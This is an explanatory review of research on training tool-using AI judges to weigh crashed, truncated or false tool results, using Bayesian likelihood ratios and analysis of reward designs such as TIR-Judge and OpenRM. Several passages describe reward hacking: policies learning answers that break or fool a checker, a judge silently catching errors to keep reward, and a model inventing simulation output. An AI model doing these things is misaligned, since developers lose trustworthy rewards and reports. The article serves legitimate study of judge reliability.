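# Training tool-using AI judges to discount unreliable sources and failed tool calls

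## How a judge uses tools, and how a bad tool result changes its verdict

A judge is a language model that scores or ranks the answers of other language models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because fixed rules, such as matching an answer against a reference text, work poorly for open-ended writing. An ordinary judge sees only the request, the answer and perhaps a list of criteria. A tool-augmented judge can also run code, search the web or call other software before giving a verdict, so it can check things that reading alone does not settle, such as whether a program works or when somebody was born. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classified the tools of 34 such judges and found mostly code execution and search.

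These tools can fail. Programs crash, search services reject requests, long outputs get cut off, and web pages contain mistakes. A tool result is the text a call returns to the judge, including error messages and empty replies, and the judge has to decide how much weight to give it. Discounting a tool result means letting it affect the verdict less because the tool or the source is less reliable. Research on training judges to do this is at an early stage. Most studies of failing tools have tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files.

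Verdicts rank models on leaderboards, filter training data and serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A judge whose scores train another model is called a reward model, and the model in training is called the policy. When a wrong verdict is used as a reward, it changes the policy instead of only misplacing one answer on a leaderboard. Training makes highly scored answers more likely and poorly scored ones less likely, over many thousands of answers, so the policy learns from any error that recurs under the same conditions. If a judge's word counter breaks on apostrophes, and the judge marks down every poem whose words it cannot count, the policy learns to avoid apostrophes. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel, but many tool failures depend on some feature of the answer and so do not cancel.

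### A judging run, step by step

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, write out the run of their judge, TIR-Judge, as a loop. The judge starts from an input x, which holds the request and the answer or answers. In round k it writes a piece of reasoning rₖ and a program cₖ. An interpreter, which is separate software, runs the program and sends back the result oₖ. All of this joins the transcript of the run:

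sₖ = sₖ₋₁ + rₖ + cₖ + oₖ

Here the plus sign means placing one text after another. The judge then reads x and the whole transcript and either starts another round or gives its verdict. The verdict can be a score for one answer, a preference between two, or a choice of the best from a longer list.

Xu and colleagues show one run in which the user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 Os. The judge wrote a program to count the Os in two candidate letters and check that they were all in capitals. Both letters had enough Os, with 58 and 60, but only the first was all in capitals, and the judge preferred it.

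A judge can use search in the same loop. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a judge that compares two long answers by querying Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. Each result enters the judge's context before the judge chooses its next call.

This loop doesn't mark results as trustworthy or untrustworthy. An error message, an empty reply and a correct count all appear in the same position, oₖ, as text alongside the judge's own reasoning. Everything the judge writes afterwards, including its next call, depends on that text, so a bad result in the first round can also misdirect later rounds.

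### A poem and a date

Suppose a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words, and the policy writes one with 362 words. The judge writes a short program to count them. If the check works, the program prints 362 and the poem passes.

In a second case, a user asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, and the policy correctly answers April 30, 1916. The judge runs a web search. An example in Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool* shows this same query returning an encyclopaedia entry that contains the date. Given that result, the judge passes the answer.

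A judge takes a tool result at face value when it treats whatever the tool returns as evidence about the answer. Each check can go wrong in three ways, which lead such a judge to the following verdicts.

| Check | What goes wrong | What the judge reads | Verdict at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | The call crashes | A syntax error and no count | Fail: nothing shows that the poem reaches 350 words |
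| Poem | The result stops partway | Word counts for the first five of seven stanzas, adding up to 258 | Fail: the poem has 258 words |
| Poem | The result is complete but false | The number 342 | Fail: the poem is 8 words short |
| Date | The call crashes | An error code for too many requests | Fail: no source supports the date |
| Date | The result stops partway | The first half of an obituary that gives the birth date near its end | Fail: the source does not contain the date |
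| Date | The result is complete but false | A page that gives the year as 1918 | Fail: a source contradicts the date |

All six verdicts are wrong, since the poem is long enough and the date is correct. In the crashes, the judge mistook a failed check for a failed answer. The syntax error could have occurred because the judge pasted the poem into its program between single quotation marks, and the apostrophe in the first "don't" ended the quotation early. Such an error gives no information about the poem's length.

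Working tools routinely cut long results short, because a model can read only so much text at once. OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, truncates ordinary oversized results and still reports them as successful.

The program that produces the false count of 342 runs without an error. It splits the text at spaces, but in 20 places the poem joins two words with a long dash and no space, as in "the gate—and then", and the program counts each pair as one word. The test cases in npm's *word count*, the page for a word-counting package, treat a pair like this as two words. The package's developer also warns that simple counters make the opposite mistake with contractions, counting each as more than one word. GNU's *What to Count?*, a page from a programming manual, describes a similar bug, in which a program counts eleven words and symbols in a piece of code that has ten. It splits one hyphenated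 name into three words and skips an asterisk. These mistakes partly cancel, so the total is off by only one and looks more reliable than the method is.

Bad results can also favour bad answers. A counter that splits words at apostrophes counts a 340-word poem with 15 contractions as 355 words, so the poem wrongly passes the length requirement. The mistaken page supports an answer that gives Shannon's birth year as 1918. Passing every answer the judge cannot check is also unsafe, because a policy trained on such a judge can gain reward by writing answers that break the checker.

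Small tool errors may not matter. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) express this with a tolerance ε. If o is the tool's output and o* is the correct output, intervention is necessary only when the distance d(o, o*) exceeds ε, because larger errors make the final result worse. For the 362-word poem, a counter can miss 12 words without changing a pass-or-fail verdict, but missing 13 gives a count of 349 and reverses it. The date has no such margin, because one wrong digit in the year reverses the verdict.

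### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces a visible sign, such as an error message or a timeout notice. A silent failure produces a result that looks normal but is wrong, incomplete or out of date. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) makes this distinction in a study of agents. The study's loud faults are a timeout, a missing tool and a call rejected as if a parameter had been renamed. Its quiet fault changes the content of a returned value but keeps its type and shape, such as by moving a number by 20 to 60 percent.

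Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), who also study agents, set stricter conditions for a silent error in *RITE*. The result must differ from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, look plausible, fit the expected format and carry no failure signal. One type they list is the stale value, which was once correct but no longer is. A model can recognise a stale value only if it has dated evidence to compare it with, and often it has none.

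By these definitions, the crashes in the table are loud and the complete but false results are silent. A result that stops partway can be either, depending on whether the tool adds a notice such as "output truncated". Empty replies are harder to classify. The search tool that Anthropic documents returns an empty list and no error when nothing matches. That could mean no page gives the date, or that the judge misspelled the name. *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Winston and Just, 2025) describes the equivalent for code, a program that runs successfully but prints nothing because it lacks a print statement.

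The software between the tool and the model also affects whether a failure reaches the judge as an explicit error. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a documentation page for a standard that connects models to tools, separates tool errors, which the model reads, from protocol errors, which it never sees. Anthropic's search tool returns its error codes inside a response whose status is "success", so a program that checks only the status would miss them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of a personal-assistant agent in daily use, has one category for errors that the system hides or dilutes, and another for errors that a language model turns into fluent, plausible text. A judge faces the second risk whenever its search tool uses a language model to summarise pages. If the page on Shannon fails to load, for example, the judge may receive a fluent paragraph about Shannon instead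 of an error.

### Where a failure comes from

Sun and colleagues trace a bad tool output to the tool's input, to missing context, or to the tool itself. A judge needs a somewhat different list of causes, because it works with sources that other people wrote and the answer it is judging can also cause an error. The cause may be the tool, the source, the judge's own faulty call, or that answer.

The tool is at fault when a search service is down, limits the number of requests, or cuts off the end of a long output. The result then carries little or no information about the answer, and a second attempt may work.

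A source can be wrong even when the tools work correctly. For example, the search finds a page and the page loads in full, but its author got the year wrong. Repeating the call returns the same page, so the judge can discover the mistake only by comparing the page with other evidence.

Judges also make faulty calls. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, lists wrong argument values, wrong argument types and invented function names among the recurring errors, and a judge that writes its own calls can make any of them. In their judge's instructions, Xu and colleagues warn that each program runs independently, so if the judge stores the poem in a variable in one program and counts its words in the next, the second program will not find it. Such errors usually produce an error message, but a vague search query can return the birth date of a different Shannon without one.

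The answer being judged can also cause a tool error, and the error is then evidence about the answer. Suppose a user asks for a sorting program and the policy submits code with a loop that never ends. The judge runs it, and the tool stops it at the time limit. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists a specific error code for this, separate from the one for a tool that is temporarily unavailable. A judge that blamed the timeout on the tool would pass a program that does not work. But a needlessly slow test written by the judge would return the same error code, so the judge can't identify the cause from the message alone. Running the submitted code on a list of three numbers would help the judge tell whether the program or the test is at fault.

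### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. For a judge, each example is a complete run with its reasoning, tool calls and correct verdict. Training adjusts the model to give each next token (a word or part of a word) in the run a higher probability. Xu and colleagues do not apply this adjustment to the tool results, so their judge learns to write tool calls but not to predict what the tools return. Imitation can teach only what the examples contain, so a judge cannot learn to repeat a check after a truncated count from runs in which every tool works.

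Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that needs a way to score attempts but doesn't need example runs. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes small. Developers can use GRPO to train a judge by rewarding correct verdicts, as Hu and colleagues do, or to train a policy using a judge's scores as rewards.

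A single crashed tool call can noticeably distort training. Say the policy writes four poems, all longer than 350 words, and the judge's word counter crashes on one of them. A judge that treats the crash as the poem's failure gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the three counted poems each receive an advantage of +0.58 and the uncounted one receives −1.73. Training then makes the uncounted poem less likely, even though it was long enough. With a working counter, the four rewards would have been equal and GRPO would have given every poem an advantage of zero.

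## How far a tool result should move a verdict

A judge usually has some idea whether an answer is right before it calls a tool. For example, based on what it learned in training, it might give the policy's answer about Claude Shannon's birth date a 0.60 probability of being correct. The judge then searches the web and finds a page that supports the date. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much the page should raise that probability.

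The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the answer is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. A probability of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the tool result, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the answer is correct, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Discounting a tool result means using a ratio closer to 1. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

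A judge need not write out this sum. Developers can use the rule as a target and compare the judge's verdicts with it, regardless of how the judge reached them.

### Hit rates and false alarms

The ratio depends on the tool's hit rate, which is how often it supports correct answers, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it supports wrong ones. When the tool supports an answer, the ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. When it contradicts an answer, the ratio is (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

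Suppose a search tool is right 90% of the time, whether the answer it checks is correct or wrong. If it supports Shannon's date, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.10 = 9, so the odds that the date is correct rise from 1.5 to 13.5 and the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.93. For a tool that is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 2.25 and the probability to 0.69. If the tool contradicts the date, the probability falls to 0.14 with the 90% tool and to 0.50 with the 60% tool.

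Real tools rarely have equal error rates in both directions. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how well language models spot fabricated references in bibliographies. The hit rate is the share of fabricated references that a model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine references that it flags. The last two columns, calculated from those rates, give the factor by which each verdict should multiply the odds that a reference is fabricated.

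| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio after a flag | Ratio after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 9.5 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 2.0 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 0.967 | 0.478 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 1.3 | 0.30 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 flags 91% of the fabricated references but also 70% of the genuine ones, so its flags are nearly worthless as evidence. A flag from Gemini 2.5 Pro is strong evidence of fabrication, even though the model misses more than half of the fabrications. Database lookups made GPT-5.1's clean verdicts much more informative but did not improve the value of its flags. A judge that gave each checker a single trust score would miss this difference between flags and clean verdicts.

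The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. If a judge already gives a reference a 0.60 probability of being fabricated, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises that to 0.75. If the judge instead starts from the 2% rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, the same flag raises the probability only to 0.04.

The number of possible wrong answers also affects the ratio. A mistaken page about Shannon could give any of thousands of wrong dates, so it would seldom match a policy's wrong answer by chance. A matching date is therefore better evidence than the 90% figure suggests, unless the page and the policy repeat the same common mistake.

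### When a failed call is evidence

Suppose the search service is down and the judge receives an error. Outages are equally likely whether Shannon was born in 1916 or 1918, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.60. It shouldn't drop to zero or move to 0.50, because the judge still has whatever knowledge produced the 0.60.

Some failures depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the judge gives a submitted sorting program a 0.60 probability of being correct, and that 2% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones run past the time limit. A timeout then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, which lowers the probability to 0.13.

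If the judge receives only a vague "no response" and the service also drops 10% of all calls regardless of the program, the message appears for 11.8% of correct programs and 28% of incorrect ones. The ratio is 0.42, so the probability that the program is correct falls to 0.39. With a specific error code, the judge could go down to 0.13 for a real timeout or stay at 0.60 for an outage.

When a tool call fails, the judge has to consider whether the failure would be more likely if the answer were wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied judges without tools and scored each invalid verdict as half "correct" and half "incorrect" because they considered it uninformative. They mention that a verdict can be invalid because the judge ran out of space for its reasoning. If that happens more on hard problems, where wrong answers are also more common, an invalid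 verdict is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

Empty search results need the same treatment. Kim and colleagues gave models access to database lookups, and the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although each database lacks many genuine papers. Suppose a database lacks 20% of genuine papers and all fabricated ones. Finding no match then multiplies the odds that the reference is genuine by 0.2. If 2% of references are fabricated, a reference with no match still has a 91% chance of being genuine.

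### Silent failures weaken every result

When a tool call returns an error message, the judge can set the likelihood ratio for that call to 1, which leaves the verdict unchanged, and still trust the next call. A silent failure gives no such signal, so the judge has to move the ratio closer to 1 for every result that might be affected.

Suppose the 90% search tool fails silently on 30% of calls and then supports or contradicts the date at random, like a coin flip. The two rates become:

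hit rate = 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.78

false-alarm rate = 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.22

The ratio falls from 9 to about 3.5, and a supporting result now raises the probability from 0.60 to only 0.84. Seventy percent of the calls still work as well as before, and a supporting result from one of them should raise the probability to 0.93, but the judge cannot distinguish these calls from the failed ones. A judge that could would use a ratio of 9 for the working calls and 1 for the rest.

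Philosophers who study testimony use a similar model. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) analyses a version by Bovens and Hartmann in which a source is either perfectly reliable or a "randomizer", whose reports are unrelated to the truth. A tool that is right 90% of the time is equivalent to one that works perfectly on 80% of calls and flips a coin on the other 20%. With the extra silent failures, the share of calls on which it works perfectly drops to 56%.

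The coin need not be fair, and the Bovens–Hartmann model has a parameter for its bias. For example, the search tool might summarise pages with a language model, and on the failed 30% of calls the summary might repeat the date in the judge's query. The tool then supports every answer when it fails. Its support is weaker evidence than before, because although its hit rate rises to 0.93, its false-alarm rate rises to 0.37. The ratio is therefore 2.5, and the probability reaches only 0.79.

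### Three pages that copy one source

The judge can multiply the ratios of several pages that support the date only if the pages are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper on the formal theory of evidence, defines sources as independent when each one's report is unaffected by what the others report. Independent pages that track the truth will still tend to agree, but none of them will support the date because another page did.

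Suppose three pages support Shannon's date and each comes from a source that is right 60% of the time. If they are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, and the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.84. If two of the pages are exact copies of the third, they would repeat its date whether it was right or wrong. Each copy then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability should rise only to 0.69, the same as with the original page alone.

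Partial copying falls in between. Suppose each of the two later pages has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise reports an independent check of the date. If the date is correct, a later page matches the first with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.80. If the date is wrong, it matches with probability 0.70. Each later page therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.70, or about 1.14, and the three pages together give a probability of 0.75 that the date is correct.

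Reports can also depend on each other without copying, for instance when several models share blind spots. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, cites a finding that nine leading judges together count as about two independent votes. If each judge were right 60% of the time, nine independent votes for a claim would raise its probability from 0.60 to 0.98, while two would raise it to 0.77.

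Repeated calls to one tool raise the same difficulty. Suppose the 90% tool either works perfectly for a whole session (probability 0.8) or flips a new coin on every call (probability 0.2). Two supporting results have a probability of 0.85 if the date is correct and 0.05 if it is wrong, so their combined ratio is 17. A judge that multiplied 9 by 9 would get 81. Merdes and colleagues warn against such step-by-step updating, in which a model treats each new report from a source as unrelated to the earlier ones.

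### The cost of discounting too much

A judge can also trust its tools too little. If it treats the 90% search tool as a 60% one, a supporting page puts the probability that Shannon's date is correct at 0.69 instead of 0.93, and a contradicting page puts it at 0.50 instead of 0.14. Depending on how much confidence a verdict requires, the judge may then reject correct answers, pass wrong ones or decline to decide, even though it has good evidence in its context.

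Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested how tool results affect an agent's accuracy by keeping its instructions and tools fixed and changing only what the tools returned. On a fact-checking test, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B labelled 84.2% of claims correctly with good evidence, 67.1% with no evidence and 11.0% with misleading evidence. Ignoring a good tool therefore lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points, and believing a bad one by 56.

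On these figures, an agent that always believes its tool does better than one that always ignores it as long as fewer than about 23% of the claims come with misleading evidence. This break-even point depends heavily on how well the model answers without evidence. On questions that require combining several pages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.1 with good evidence, 2.9 with none and 0.1 with misleading evidence. Because it scored so low without evidence, always believing the tool would be the better policy until about 93% of the questions had misleading evidence. Always ignoring the tool suits only a judge that answers well without it, and weighing each result should do better than either fixed policy.

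Weak evidence can help if it is given a low weight. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies learned from their own most common answers, aided by a tool whose approvals were right only 25 to 39% of the time. Using those approvals to adjust the weight of each vote improved results on all 15 combinations of model and test, but using the tool to discard answers outright made results worse. An approval that is right a third of the time is informative if, for example, only a tenth of all answers are correct, because it raises the odds that an answer is correct from 1/9 to 1/2, a factor of 4.5.

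There is also some evidence that models can become more sceptical of tool results without losing much accuracy. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the tool results given to 14 models working as agents. On average, the models adopted the false web-search results 68.0% of the time. Prompts that told them to verify results reduced this and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

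### Reliability is rarely known and does not stay fixed

Current models can do the arithmetic. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave general-purpose models an invented world of protein types, with prior probabilities and exact odds for every experimental result. Only the models that reasoned before answering computed nearly perfect posteriors. When the formula had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of a simulation it had not run. With a code tool, it ran a real simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

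A judge in use isn't given a tool's hit and false-alarm rates, so it must estimate them. It can compare the tool's past results with known answers or, more riskily, check whether new results fit what the judge already believes.

A tool's reliability can vary widely by subject, so one average per tool would not be enough. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Drugs.com, which is more credible about drugs than about films. According to Gupta and Joshi, code-based checkers that compare an answer with a reference by fixed rules accept 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% in general science. Suppose such a checker never accepts a wrong answer, and the judge starts with a 0.60 probability that the answer is correct. A rejection should then lower that probability to between 0.10 and 0.17 in mathematics,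 but only to between 0.39 and 0.49 in science.

A judge's reliability also depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B, judging without tools, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model but only 17% of those written by a stronger one. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its approval would have a likelihood ratio of at most 3.1 for the weak model and 1.2 for the stronger one. Reliability can also depend on when a source was published. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the share of genuine references that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged rose from 41.1% to 75.9% for papers published after its training data ended. A flag on such a paper cannot have a likelihood ratio above 1.3, even if GPT-5.1 flags every fabricated reference.

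A policy in training can lower the ratio further by learning to make false claims that the search tool supports. Suppose this raises the tool's false-alarm rate on the policy's answers from 0.10 to 0.45 while its hit rate stays at 0.90. The correct ratio then falls from 9 to 2. If the tool supports an answer with a prior of 0.60, the judge should raise that probability to 0.75, but a judge relying on the old measurements would raise it to 0.93.

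Developers can update some of these estimates during training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimate how often a checker rejects correct answers by sending some of its rejections to an appeal, and then use that estimate to correct the policy's training. The estimate does not cover wrongful approvals, which a policy gains from when it exploits the checker. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the correction against approvals that a policy had learned to trigger.

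## What current training rewards teach judges about their tools

A judge that doesn't know its tools' error rates could still learn from experience how far to trust them, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. But this works only if doubting a bad result earns more reward than believing it, and if bad results are common enough in training for the difference to affect what the judge learns. Developers have rewarded judges for correct verdicts, and some have added a bonus or penalty for how the judge used its tools, but they have not separately rewarded judges for noticing that a result is wrong.

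### Early judges with tools

*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, an early reward model trained to use tools. Its seven tools included a calculator, a code interpreter, a weather service and Google search. Themis picked the better answer in 93.3% of test pairs, compared with 75.6% for the same base model trained without tools. Its 13,604 training examples gave it little practice with failed tool calls, because Li and colleagues discarded every run whose tool results had parsing errors.

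They also tested whether the verdicts depended on the tools. They took pairs that Themis had judged correctly and altered the tool result, for example by changing the weather in New York from "Sunny" to "Raining", so that the right answer became wrong. Accuracy on the new labels dropped only slightly, so Themis mostly changed its verdicts to match. Following the tool is reasonable for the weather on a past date, since the model has no other information, but a judge that believed every tool result would pass the same test.

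Themis did poorly on one tool, Google search. After training on all the tools together, it got 64.9% of the search pairs right, while the model without tools got 72.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mix of training data, especially material from Reddit, rather than to false search results.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that checking facts with Google sometimes lowered their system's scores. The system prompts existing models and does not train them to use tools. It adds a conventional reward model's score to the results of separate checks on facts and instructions. The fact check can use Google or the model's own knowledge. With GPT-4o mini, switching to Google lowered the overall score from 72.5 to 70.3 and the score on the knowledge questions in the JudgeBench test from 68.2 to 60.7. With the weaker Llama3-8B, the JudgeBench score rose from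 52.9 to 55.2, perhaps because that model had less knowledge of its own. Peng and colleagues suggest noisy or irrelevant pages as one possible reason for the losses but did not investigate further. Every check has a fixed weight of 1, so the system cannot give less weight to a fact check based on a poor page.

Findeis and colleagues (2025) studied whether code execution and web search improve judges. Xu and colleagues summarise the study as finding consistent but task-dependent gains, and they mention no harm from noisy tools.

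### The price of a crash in TIR-Judge

Xu and colleagues objected that such systems mostly relied on prompts, so the judge never learned when to call a tool or how to use the result. They trained TIR-Judge by reinforcement learning on about 26,000 preference examples covering helpfulness, reasoning, programming, safety and instruction following. The judge can run at most three programs per example. If a program crashes, the judge receives only the last line of the error message. The training update excludes the interpreter's output, as it does in fine-tuning.

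The reward for a run is:

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × C)

R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. C is 1 if the run is clean and 0 otherwise. A clean run follows the required output format, stays within the three-call limit and contains no program that produces an error. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, a clean run also uses no tools.

Suppose the judge is checking the 362-word poem and its first program crashes on an apostrophe. The judge fixes the quotation marks, reruns the program, gets 362 and correctly passes the poem. This run receives a reward of 0.1. It would have received 1.0 if the first program had worked, and 0 if the verdict had been wrong.

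TIR-Judge is trained with a variant of GRPO that uses the same formula for advantages. If four attempts at the poem are two clean successes, one recovery from a crash and one wrong verdict, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0. The clean successes each get an advantage of +1.00, the recovery gets −0.89 and the wrong verdict gets −1.10. Training therefore discourages the recovery almost as strongly as the wrong verdict.

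The effect reverses on hard examples. If the other three attempts all reach wrong verdicts, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the recovery receives +1.73. Training therefore reinforces recovering from crashes, but mainly on examples where the judge rarely gets a clean run.

The penalty also applies regardless of what caused the error. Even if a submitted program crashes because it is faulty, a correct verdict based on that crash gets a reward of only 0.1, unless the judge's own code catches the error. A judge could protect its reward by catching every error, whether or not its code prints what went wrong. This does no harm if the code prints the error, but if it prints nothing, it hides a failure the judge would otherwise have seen.

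Shortening the error message removes another clue. The last line of a Python error usually gives the error's type and a short description, such as that a variable does not exist. The lines above it show where the error happened, which would help the judge tell a bug in its own test from a bug in the submission.

Xu and colleagues also filtered out failures when they chose runs for fine-tuning. One version, TIR-Judge-Distill, started by imitating about 10,000 successful runs by Gemini-2.5-Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned from its own runs, but only those with a correct verdict, the right format and no interpreter errors. If several runs on a prompt qualified, they kept one, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls. These examples cannot show a judge recovering from an interpreter error. They also rarely show it checking a result twice, because the selection rule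 favors a run that counts the words once over one that counts them by two methods.

### Code that runs can still be wrong

A code tool can make a judge worse if the judge hasn't been trained to use it. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on PPE Correctness, a group of tests in which a judge should score correct answers above incorrect ones. When the model scored answers one at a time, it averaged 61.1 without code execution and 56.7 with it. Code raised its mathematics score from 64.2 to 72.4 but lowered its instruction-following score from 57.4 to 34.0. After training, two versions of the judge, TIR-Judge-Distill and TIR-Judge-Zero, averaged 71.0 and 70.3. A judge trained on the same data without code did worse on reasoning and instruction following, so the tool accounts for part of the gain.

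Xu and colleagues also counted the code errors of the three models with eight billion parameters:

| Type of error | Qwen3-8B with code, untrained | TIR-Judge-Distill | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 4.95% | 3.65% | 1.20% |
| Runtime | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Format | 0.97% | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Syntax errors fell by about three quarters in TIR-Judge-Zero. But even in the untrained model, visible errors look too rare to explain a loss of 23 points on instruction following. The score of 34.0 is also well below the 50 that random scoring would give, so many runs may have ended without a usable score. Xu and colleagues saw something similar in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which sometimes called tools too often and failed to finish. So much of what the model learned in training may have been how to choose a check, write it correctly and stop.

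The table leaves out programs that run without an error but return a wrong value. The word counter that gives 342 for a 362-word poem would count as error-free, and if the judge still reached the right verdict, the run would earn the full 1.0.

The reward for correct verdicts discourages this mistake. A judge that believes the count of 342 fails the poem and gets no reward. It can avoid the mistake by writing a counter that handles dashes or by doubting the count. Training is more likely to produce good counters than doubt, because a better counter works for every poem, while doubt only helps if something suggests that this particular count is wrong. As the judge's programs improve, believing their output also becomes more reasonable. The habit of believing tool output could be harmful with a search tool, because the judge cannot correct a web page by writing better code.

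### OpenRM and the choice of search tool

Hu and colleagues trained their search-using judge, OpenRM, on about 27,000 pairs of long answers. Its reward is:

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) × λ × R_tool

R_EM is 1 if the judge picks the better answer and 0 otherwise. R_tool is 1 if the judge chooses the right tool, and λ, normally 0.5, sets the size of this bonus. The sign term is 1 after a correct verdict and 0 after a wrong one, so the judge gets the bonus only when its verdict is correct. With λ at 0.5, a correct verdict earns 1.5 with the right tool and 1 without it, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

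The judge's instructions recommend scientific papers for research questions and Wikipedia for everyday ones. The bonus depends on which source the judge chooses and not on what the search returns, so the judge gets the same bonus for a useless page as for a decisive one.

Hu and colleagues tried other versions of the reward. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge largely stopped searching and guessed. One of their example pairs suggests why guessing could work, because one answer begins with an admission that the information provided does not cover the topic, a strong hint that it is the worse answer. When they rewarded tool choice even after wrong verdicts, the judge searched too much. Doubling λ made no significant difference.

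*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that answers questions about images. Cutting the reward by 10% whenever the agent used a tool made it search too little, and rewarding every call made it search on nearly every question. These experiments show that rewards can control how often a model searches, which is a separate problem from teaching it how much to trust the results.

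OpenRM had little chance to learn to discount unreliable sources or failed tool calls. During training, it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. Both contain errors, but neither resembles the open web, with its spam, copied articles and pages written to mislead. Searching a fixed collection also avoids most of the outages and request limits of a live search service.

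The way Hu and colleagues made the training pairs also rewards judges for believing what they retrieve. They had a language model write a question about a document, then answer it twice, once with the document and once without. They always labelled the answer written with the document as better, so if the document contained a mistake, the label would still favour the answer that repeated it. A judge that found the document and believed it would nearly always earn the reward.

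OpenRM has a rule for searches that find nothing. Its instructions call retrieval "commonly imperfect" and tell the judge to try different queries, then stop after two failed attempts and decide with what it has. This is sensible, but the judge is instructed to do it rather than taught to by the reward. The rule also covers only missing evidence, not pages that are relevant but wrong.

The judge can use a search result loosely, as one of the paper's showcase runs shows. It compared two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture and searched Wikipedia, which returned material about Slavic influences. The judge took this as consistent with the first answer, then preferred that answer for its details about Ottoman dishes and borrowed words. Hu and colleagues mark the verdict as correct, but the search result, as the judge described it, did not address the dishes that helped decide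 the verdict.

On tests that Hu and colleagues built the same way as the training data, OpenRM was right 91.3% of the time. A different judge, trained on the same data but without tools, scored 68.0%. On two outside tests, OpenRM averaged 78.5%, barely ahead of the 78.1% of RRM-7B, a judge without tools that had far more training data. Search clearly helped where the labels came from documents, but these results do not show how OpenRM would handle a false page. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenRM depends on "the availability and reliability of external tools, which may introduce bias or extra latency".

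### Newer designs from 2026

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) dropped the penalty for crashes. Its judge checks mathematical solutions with up to three Python calls and earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Under this reward, the earlier group of four attempts would score 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the recovery would receive an advantage of +0.58 instead of −0.89. The fine-tuning examples also only had to reach the correct verdict, so they could include runs with crashes.

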